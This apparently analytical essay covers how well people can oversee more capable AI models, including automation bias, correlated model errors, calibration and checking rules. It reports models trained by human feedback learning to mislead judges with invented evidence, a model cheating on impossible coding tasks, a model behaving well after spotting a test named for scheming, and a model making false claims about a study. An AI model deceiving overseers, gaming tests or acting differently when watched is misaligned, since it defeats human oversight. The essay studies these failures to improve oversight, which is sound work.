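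These participants were not specialists, and experts might have added more. Still, the results fit earlier findings. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. When the AI was better than the people, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone.

### Checking less when errors are rare

Overseers also have less reason to check a stronger model's answers. Suppose checking an answer takes 10 minutes and catches half of all errors, and each missed error wastes five hours. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves 15 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. At a 6% error rate, it saves only nine minutes, so a sensible overseer will stop checking. Six errors in every 100 answers then get through, compared with five for the weaker model, although the overseer is still better off because not checking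 saves time.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model of the tension between an AI's quality and human effort, which predicts that a better algorithm can sometimes worsen the combined results of the human and the AI. To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. The recruiters had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the applications (Collins, *Human-AI collaboration*, 2024).

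Big Think reports that recruiters with a better AI did worse than those with a weaker one. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and tended to follow its recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and improved with practice.

The argument about capable models doesn't depend on a result this strong. Each error could become more dangerous even if the better AI improved overall results, but here overall results got worse because the drop in human effort outweighed the better recommendations. This is most likely when the AI improves only slightly, because a large improvement leaves far fewer errors to miss.

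Automation bias can weaken checking even when overseers intend to be careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that the bias gets worse when people have more to think about at once, but also occurs when they have only one task. So an overseer who spends the same time on every answer can still give too little weight to signs that one is wrong.

People also become worse at finding things as those things become rarer, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

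Professionals miss targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. In breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so a radiologist may look at hundreds of normal images before seeing one that shows cancer.

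Part of the reason may be that people get used to answering "nothing there" and start giving that answer too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

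If the same thing happens when people check a model's answers, reducing the model's error rate from 50% to 1% would make an overseer about four times as likely to miss each remaining error. The overseer would still miss far fewer errors in total, because in 1,000 answers they would miss 35 of the weaker model's 500 errors and 3 of the stronger model's 10.

The size of the effect may be quite different when people look for a mistake in a legal argument rather than a knife in an X-ray. A wrong answer can also contain several clues, and an overseer who knows the subject may notice one without searching for it.

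Making people search more carefully has proved difficult. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making people respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with common targets and feedback. It also made them report more targets that weren't there.

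An employer could plant known mistakes among the model's answers that people review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection more than having two people screen the images, so a second reviewer may be as good a use of the money.

### Errors that survive human review

Someone who checks every answer carefully could still miss errors that are hard to see. Bowkis and colleagues think this is likely when AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. They worry that people will use the agents' work to judge whether the next, more powerful system is safe, and that the assessment will look convincing but be wrong.

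Researchers have proposed five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to find than errors in human research. Some of these reasons have more experimental support than others.

| Reason | How it could hide errors | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training for human approval | Removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss | An experiment whose set-up other researchers dispute |
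| Unfamiliar mistakes | Reviewers look for the mistakes people make | Argument and examples |
| Correlated research | Agents with the same training repeat one another's mistakes | Experiments show that models share errors, but the effect on safety assessments is a matter of argument |
| Volume of research | Reviewers have more to read and less time for each piece | Mostly argument, with some support from research on automation bias |
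| Arguments people can't follow | Reviewers have no way of telling whether the reasoning is sound | Argument about future systems |

As an example of an unfamiliar mistake, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could see the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

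Research with correlated errors can mislead people even when each paper is careful. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. If they all relied on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, that chance could be close to 20%. Reviewers who did not know the papers shared a theory would be far too confident.

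Researchers in most fields eventually discover such mistakes when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot depend on this, because the first clear sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system.

They concede that many errors in current models are still fairly easy to catch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for example, tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but people can notice the cheating when they know the task has no solution. They also compare AI with human researchers, not weaker models with stronger ones, so the comparison bears on the argument about capable models only to the extent that their reasons grow stronger with capability. That seems likely for arguments people can't follow, but less certain for unfamiliar mistakes, since a better model might stop making some of them.

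The main experiment on training for approval is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's ratings. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

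Training made the models' answers more convincing but barely more accurate. To see whether the errors had become harder to catch, Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after training, using only questions that the model got wrong both times. This avoids the selection problem.

| | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
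| Stories, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them. People spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they were not putting in less effort. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being right, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

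Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The program that scored the answers was not given the stories either, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether the answer was right. The trained model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and then argue for it.

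Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the stories with general user preferences, but gave both the model and the scoring program the full text, used a newer base model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model raising its score while its answers got worse. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

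The original results are therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people. They may still be informative about the work that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where the people or programs scoring an answer can't tell whether it is right. Training under those conditions rewards a model for being persuasive. But the model in the original experiment usually lacked the information it needed to be right, whereas a more capable model may be able to find the right answer and be rewarded for giving it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how strongly the experiment shows that models act on it.

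### Answers that are easy to check

How hard an error is to find depends on the task as well as the model. Following Jan Leike, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Writing code for an experiment is fairly crisp, because people can run it and see whether it works. Deciding what the experiment implies about a future system's safety is much fuzzier. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Almost anyone can confirm that a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define exactly what a bus looks like.

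If an overseer can check an answer without following the model's reasoning, a stronger model's error need not be harder to catch. For example, a test that shows a program gives the wrong total works whether a weak or a strong model wrote the program. But the overseer has to run the right test, and the faulty programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues passed the tests people wrote.

Overseers can often turn a hard question into easier ones. Bowman and colleagues report that one participant's most reliable method for the stories was to ask for a quotation that contained the answer, then look it up without reading the whole story. The credit associate could similarly ask for the clause that limits a holding and the page that gives the fund's value, and quickly confirm both. Finding out whether a later amendment had replaced the clause would be harder, because nothing in the model's answer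 would point to a document it had overlooked.

Xu and colleagues tested a more systematic version. Their model divided each question into smaller ones and passed those it was least sure of to people. On the low-confidence questions, this raised accuracy by 25 points for the stories and 10 points for facts that people could search for. It lowered accuracy by 42 points on difficult graduate-level science questions, and every answer on the tests of deception was wrong. Breaking a task down helps only if the parts include what might be wrong. In the deception tests, the model divided up the surface topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

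Showing overseers both sides of a question can also help. In the smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read the model's best argument for each answer before discussing the question with it. They were more likely than the others to answer correctly when the model's initial guess was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the researchers do not treat this difference as an overall benefit. In the main experiment, the model's suggested research questions did not help.

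Being able to check an answer helps overseers only if they do it, and few people would think to check the simple sums that Zhou and colleagues saw capable models get wrong.

### Whether other models make the same errors

An overseer could also ask another model to check the answer. This works best if the two models make different mistakes, but there is good evidence that models often make the same ones and that the overlap grows as they improve.

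*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on several large sets of questions, one of which had answers from 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models. Two related models from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

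Pairs of more accurate models agree more often because both are right more often, so a measure of how similar their errors are must adjust for accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) made this adjustment and still found that similarity rose strongly with capability. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the rise, because similarity increased only slightly with difficulty. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that similar training may contribute.

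Errors that two models share are especially dangerous because the second model will seem to confirm the first. An overseer who gets the same answer from three models may feel much surer than one who asked only the first, but has little more reason to be sure.

A common formula shows how quickly this reduces the value of extra opinions. If n judges have equally reliable scores and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, averaging their scores is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

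effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent judges.

In the legal benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 95% of the time.

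Other models can still be useful if the overseer treats disagreement as a warning instead of taking a vote. The best of the 15 models was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, but only 1.6% were missed by all 15. At least one other model therefore had the right answer for about five in six of the best model's errors, and an overseer who investigated every disagreement would have had a chance to catch all of those.

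With 15 models, however, disagreements may be so common that the overseer would have to investigate a large share of the questions. With fewer models, the overseer would have less to investigate but would miss more errors. If models' mistakes keep becoming more alike, fewer mistakes will produce a disagreement.

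## How much weight to give a stronger model's confidence

The last premise of the argument is that the fall in the number of errors does not make up for the greater danger of each one. A short calculation shows when that is true:

harmful confident errors per 1,000 tasks = 1,000 × error rate × share of errors that are confident × share of those the overseer misses

The table applies it to two invented models.

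| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Share of errors that are confident | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share of those the overseer misses | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Harmful confident errors per 1,000 tasks | 54 | 36 |

An error by the stronger model is four times as likely as one by the weaker model to be both confident and missed (72% against 18%). But the stronger model makes only a sixth as many errors, so fewer of its errors are both confident and missed overall, and the premise is false on these numbers.

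If the overseer trusts the better model with three times as many tasks, the total becomes 108 errors, twice the weaker model's. The extra 2,000 tasks account for 72 of them. Whether those 72 errors are a loss depends on who did the tasks before. If employees did them and let 80 errors through, handing them to the model is a small improvement. If nobody did them because a mistake would have been too damaging, all 72 errors are new.

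For a fixed set of tasks, an overseer can sometimes tell which model is safer without knowing anything about confidence. The stronger model makes 50 errors per 1,000 tasks, so even an overseer who missed all of them would miss fewer than the 54 errors that already get past them with the weaker model. In the test on law school questions, DeepSeek's chat model made 56 errors and its reasoning model made four, so the chat model would have been safer only for someone who caught at least 53 of its errors. The premise is more plausible when the improvement is small, or when people use a better model to take on more work or riskier work.

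The error rate is the easiest input to estimate, because an overseer can check a sample of answers. The share of errors that are confident varies too much between models for one model's figure to be used for another. With the full folder of fund documents, it ranged from 47% to 92% across six models of similar accuracy. The share that overseers miss is much less certain. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted between 30% and 70% of wrong answers, but few studies compare a weak model with a strong one.

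We know least about how much more work people will delegate and how much harm each missed error will then do. More work can also raise the miss rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more code. Suppose an overseer with enough time would miss 30% of the stronger model's confident errors. On 3,000 tasks, the overseer would miss 36 of the 120 errors, but would miss all 120 if the extra work left no time for review.

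### Updating on a single answer

An overseer with one answer to judge needs a different calculation. It starts from the odds that the answer is right, meaning the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. High stated confidence changes those odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(high confidence if right) / P(high confidence if wrong)

The old odds come from the model's record on similar tasks. The fraction is how many times more often the model is confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Here are two more invented models.

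| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of high confidence if right | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Chance of high confidence if wrong | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance of being right, given high confidence | 84% | 92% |
| Chance of being right, given low confidence | 36% | 47% |
| Answers with low confidence | 50% | 4% |

For the stronger model, the old odds are 9 to 1 and the fraction is 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. The new odds are about 11 to 1, so high confidence raises the chance of being right only from 90% to 92%. For the weaker model, the fraction is 3.5, and the chance rises from 60% to 84%. A confident answer from the stronger model is still more likely to be right, but almost all the reason to trust it comes from its record. Someone who already knew the record and trusted the answer much more after reading "99% sure" would be counting the same evidence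 twice.

The stronger model's doubt is a useful signal, unlike its high confidence. When the model expresses doubt, the chance that it is right falls from 90% to 47%. It does so on only about 4% of its answers, so an overseer can follow up on every one with little effort. An overseer who judged the model only by its record would miss this signal.

We can do the same calculation with Sánchez's results for the full folder. About 79% of GPT-5.6-sol's answers were right. It gave a confidence of 90 or more to 96 of its 97 right answers and 22 of its 26 wrong ones, so answers rated that high were still right only 81% of the time. Among Fable 5's answers with a numerical confidence, 81% were right overall, compared with 89% of those rated 90 or more and only one of the six rated below 60. The counts are small and depend on the disputed grader, but they show that the confidence of two models with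 nearly the same accuracy can deserve quite different weight.

A good track record also takes longer to establish than people tend to assume. A model that is wrong 6% of the time would give fifty right answers in a row about one time in twenty. Estimating how often a strong model is confident when wrong is harder still, because it gives so few wrong answers. At an error rate of 5%, an overseer has to check about 200 answers to find ten errors. If the model was confident in eight of those, the true share of confident errors could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. High confidence would roughly double the odds that an answer is right if the share were 44%, but would barely change them if it were 97%.

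### When to check

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, L the loss if the overseer accepts a wrong answer, d the chance that a check finds an error that is there, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the overseer pays c and still loses L whenever the check fails to find an error, for an expected total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when:

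p × L × d > c

Suppose the credit associate gets a "yes" at 95% confidence and accepts that figure, so p is 0.05. Checking the documents costs $50 in time and finds half of all errors. If a forbidden purchase would cost the fund $100,000, the check saves $2,500 on average, fifty times its cost. The associate should keep checking unless the model is right more than 99.9% of the time. If the answer were for an internal memo, where a mistake would cost $500, the check would save only $12.50 on average, and the associate should skip it.

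Stated confidence therefore matters most when the stakes are moderate. With $100,000 at risk, the associate should check the answer regardless of whether the model's stated confidence is 80% or 99%. With $1,500 at risk, the decision depends on the real chance of error. The answers that GPT-5.6-sol rated 90 or above in the full folder had an average confidence of 98%. If that figure were accurate, checking one of them would save about $15, which is less than the check costs. But only 81% of those answers were right, so a check would save about $140.

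The rule so far assumes that a check never leads someone to reject a right answer. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. If 5% of answers are wrong, and a check catches half of those but also rejects 5% of the right ones, it removes 25 wrong answers and about 48 right ones from every 1,000. Where rejecting a right answer does serious harm, the expected loss should be added to c on the right-hand side of the rule.

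Overseers who can't check every answer that deserves it should start with the checks that save the most per hour. This order can differ a lot from checking the model's least confident answers first. If two checks take equally long and work equally well, an answer given with 95% confidence and $100,000 at stake should come before one given with 60% confidence and $1,000 at stake.

### Measuring calibration where the work is

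All of this needs a realistic value for p, which a model's general calibration figures may not provide. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested nine models on three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o, now an old model, got 90% right on an easy set, with a calibration error of 7 points. It got 56% right on a moderately difficult set, with an error of 32 points, and 35% right on the hardest, with an error of 45 points. The error varied so much with difficulty that an average across the three sets would not have described any of them.

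Overseers should therefore measure calibration separately for each kind of work and include difficult cases, since a model's performance on routine cases may reveal little about how it behaves on cases beyond its ability. The form of the answer also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but when 15 models wrote their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. The multiple-choice results predicted very well which models would write better answers, but a lawyer who used them to estimate the chance of an error in a written opinion would have put it far too low.

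Chhikara also tried to reduce overconfidence by giving models four possible answers, one of them right. The idea comes from psychology, where asking people to consider alternatives makes them less overconfident. On the hardest set, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73% and its calibration error fell to 4 points, but on the easy set its calibration got slightly worse. An overseer can seldom use the method in this form, because someone who could put the right answer on the list would not need the model.

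Even careful calibration tests cover only questions whose answers somebody knows. If the graders share one of the model's misconceptions, they will mark its error as correct, and the model will look well calibrated where the overseer needs a warning.

### Correcting scores from past results

Once an overseer has a record of how often the model was right at each level of stated confidence, correcting that confidence is simple. The usual method fits a rising curve that converts each level of stated confidence into the accuracy the model has achieved at that level. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 graded examples were enough for a substantial improvement on mathematical questions, using scores calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer.

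A correction like this gives the overseer a more accurate value for p, which helps them decide whether a type of answer needs checking at all. But it can't improve resolution, because a rising curve leaves the answers in the same order. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, the fitted curve rose in all 22 combinations of model and task, so an overseer who reviewed the least confident tenth of the answers would have reviewed the same ones before and after the correction.

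Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex attempted 100 software tasks and succeeded at 35. A second copy of the model reviewed the finished work and put the average chance of success at 73%. Rescaling those estimates cut the calibration error from 42 points to 1, so a manager could have learned from them that about a third of the work was sound. They would have been little help in identifying which third, because the second copy had rated a success above a failure only 58% of the time, which could easily be chance. Rescaling could not change that ranking.

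### Asking again

An overseer can also ask the model the same question several times and distrust the answer if the replies disagree. This does not depend on how certain the model says it is, and there is good evidence that it helps. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a confidence score based on agreement. When the researchers fitted the score in some languages and used it in others, its calibration error was 8 points, compared with 14 for scores based on the model's word probabilities.

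Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't expose an error it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question once in the ordinary way and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 replies meant the same thing. A standard measure of disagreement among replies ranked right answers as more reliable than inconsistent errors 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, the figure was between 36% and 54%, about as good as guessing or worse.

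Self-consistent errors matter more for stronger models. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from two families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In the larger models, inconsistent errors were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so, as one would expect from Yax and colleagues' work on firmly learned falsehoods. This is some of the best evidence that a better model's remaining errors are harder to catch. However, none of these models is close to today's strongest, and the questions were trivia and school science.

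Asking the same question repeatedly is therefore a good way to find answers the model is guessing at. When all the replies agree, the overseer can rule out a guess but should not count 16 identical replies as 16 pieces of evidence.

Asking a different model can expose some of the errors that repetition misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten replies from one model with two replies from each of five small models made by different developers. Among the 5% of answers that a model repeated most consistently, the other models disagreed more with the wrong ones than with the right ones. Adding cross-model disagreement also helped with larger models. On a set of hard factual questions, it raised the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o, but only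 from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The method works best when a question has one right answer. Two good summaries of the same article can differ widely, so disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

How often two models share an error depends partly on the definition. Tan and colleagues counted an error as shared only if the second model also repeated it every time. By that measure, a larger model from another family shared the error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one 14-billion-parameter model made self-consistent errors. This figure seems to conflict with the evidence that models' errors overlap heavily and that the overlap grows with capability, but it leaves out errors the second model makes only some of the time. An overseer who asks the second model once will therefore see false confirmations on more than 9.6% of those questions.

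Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, the share that both accept is 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, that share is 4.2%.

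Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on fixed sets of true and false claims. They found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, using one method of reading judgments from the models' internal states. In the example, switching from a same-family pair to a different-family pair would reduce false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0%. An overseer choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it. In the worst case the study reports for the models' written judgments, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

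They also describe a check that requires no knowledge of the subject. The overseer asks the model separately whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. This catches a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads, but not one that has the facts reversed, because that model will accept the false claim and reject the true one, so its answers will be consistent.

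On software tasks, agreement between models can be almost useless as evidence that they are right. Kaddour and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to predict whether an attempt would succeed before starting it. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Sending low-confidence answers to people

Many organisations would like to act automatically on answers above some level of confidence and send the rest to a person. How well this works depends on the task. In one small 2026 test of about 2,000 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, low stated confidence was a useful warning of errors in question answering but had little value in software tasks.

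Kaddour and colleagues found a similar pattern in software. Their three models succeeded at 22% to 35% of the tasks, but when the models reviewed the finished work, their estimates of the chance of success averaged 61% to 77%. About 72% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, so a team that sent only work rated below 70% to a person would have released most of the failures.

Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, lowered that share to 45%. It also roughly doubled the cost, to $0.52 per task, which is still far less than the cost of a programmer's time. Part of the improvement came from lower estimates for correct and incorrect work alike. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell as much for its successes as for its failures. The Google and Anthropic models' estimates seemed to fall mainly for failures, but with only 100 tasks that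 difference could be chance.

Even for question answering, a model's stated confidence may be a poor way to choose which answers to review. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested several alternatives on a small Google model (about 2 billion parameters) that got 81% of 10,705 questions right. They calculated what share of its answers an organisation could accept without review while keeping those answers 90% or 95% accurate.

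| Source of the confidence score | Accepted at 90% accuracy | Accepted at 95% accuracy | Accepted at 95% accuracy, unfamiliar question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states with its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same model, asked separately to judge the answer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Programs trained on the text of questions and answers | 73–75% | 9–23% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Program trained on the model's internal state | 86% | 62% | 21% |

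The model's stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though its calibration error was a respectable 7 points. It took only eight different values in more than 10,000 answers. The program that read the model's internal state distinguished right from wrong much better. At the 95% target, it left 38% of the answers for people to review, and 43% of those were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. About one in six errors still went unreviewed.

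A stronger model might state its confidence more usefully than this one, and most of the questions in the comparison came with a passage containing the answer. On the 164 questions designed around common misconceptions, the program's ranking was no better than the model's own separate judgment. That sample is too small to prove much, but misconceptions are where one would expect a consistent error to look like knowledge, even inside the model.

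Routing low-confidence answers to a person also assumes that the person will do better on them than the model. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, unaided people did worse than the model on the questions it was least sure of. These answers should go to someone with relevant expertise, or at least with access to documents the model did not use.

Routing is designed to send people only low-confidence answers, so it misses every confident error. With the stronger model in the odds calculation, people would receive 4% of the answers and only a fifth of the errors. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review some of the high-confidence answers, which would show whether the model's performance has changed. If 8% of the confident answers are wrong, a random sample of 35 has about a 95% chance of including an error, but if only 1% are wrong, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance.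 Such a sample can be used to estimate how many errors are getting through, but reviewing it stops very few of them, so the most consequential decisions still need their own checks.

### Checkable sources

Sánchez argues that people who must sign for an answer should ask for evidence they can verify instead of relying on the model's confidence. A citation is only the model's assertion that a source supports its claim. A "receipt", as Sánchez calls it, links each statement to a particular place in a fixed document, so that anyone with access to the document can check whether the statement follows.

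Citations alone are not enough. In the test on Colombian law, the models answered without internet access, and only about half of the laws and rulings they cited were correct. The others were the wrong ones or did not exist. Searching real documents helps, but the same paper cites earlier research in which commercial legal tools that retrieve documents before answering were still wrong 17% to 33% of the time.

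Sánchez found another example while writing the paper with help from Fable 5. The model produced accurate tables from the experiment's results but, in the same tone, made three false claims about how the study worked. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and checked the claims against the original files. Someone who had verified only the numbers would have missed the fabrications. A link from each claim to a file would have made the check quicker.

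Under the checking rule, good links to evidence make more answers worth checking, because they lower the cost of a check and raise the chance that it finds an error. Suppose a mistake would cost $1,000. If a check costs $50 and finds half of all errors, it is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 10%. The stronger model's confident answer in the odds calculation has an 8% chance of being wrong, so the overseer should accept it without checking. If links cut the cost to $10 and raise the detection rate to 70%, the threshold falls to 1.4%, and the same answer is worth checking.

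Those figures are invented, and Sánchez did not test whether receipts help overseers catch more errors. There are good reasons to expect that they do, especially for errors the model makes consistently. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, asking it again won't expose the error, but a contract clause that contradicts the answer still can.

Checking a model's quotes and links to sources still misses some errors. The model can quote a real clause and draw the wrong conclusion from it, or the source can be wrong. Links also won't reveal a later amendment that the model overlooked. To find one, the associate could ask the model to list every version of the mandate, then compare that list with the folder.

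### When the record no longer applies

Developers replace models often, and the new model may express confidence quite differently. Claude Sonnet 4 was far more confident than Sonnet 3.7 about the same set of answers, so someone who had learned how far to discount Sonnet 3.7's confidence figures would have had to learn again for Sonnet 4.

Calibration may also fail to carry over to a new subject or agent. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examined 448 cases in which researchers fitted a correction to a model's scores on one subject and applied it to another. The scores came from eight models that judged other models' answers. The paper warns that the corrected probabilities can become unusable even when the scores still rank the answers correctly. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a program that predicts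 from an agent's early steps whether it will succeed. Whether the predictions stayed calibrated for a new agent depended on the agent, even on tasks from the same benchmark.

Some corrections carry over better to new tasks and model versions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a separate program that learns to estimate a model's confidence. After learning from mathematical problems, the program remained well calibrated on factual questions and worked for the same model at other stages of training. It did less well when a different kind of training had changed the model's internal workings more. Developers may be able to keep using a correction after minor updates, but an overseer outside the company usually can't tell how much an update has changed. After any change of model, the safest course is to grade a new sample of answers before relying on the old record.

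An overseer can't check a model's confidence against its record when nobody learns the right answer for years. If it takes two years to find out whether an investment was sound and the developer replaces the model every six months, a complete record will always describe a model that is no longer in use. The overseer can test the new model on old cases with known outcomes, but its training data may include those outcomes, making it appear more reliable than it will be on a new case. The overseer then has to rely more on the parts of an answer that can be confirmed now, such as whether a cited clause exists and the arithmetic is right. These checks reduce the chance of error but don't show whether the final judgment is sound.

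All of these calculations also assume that the model reports its confidence honestly. Figures estimated from honest mistakes would not help an overseer judge a lie told to serve a hidden aim. Checking the documents would still offer some protection if the overseer chose which ones to open, because their contents don't depend on the model's honesty.
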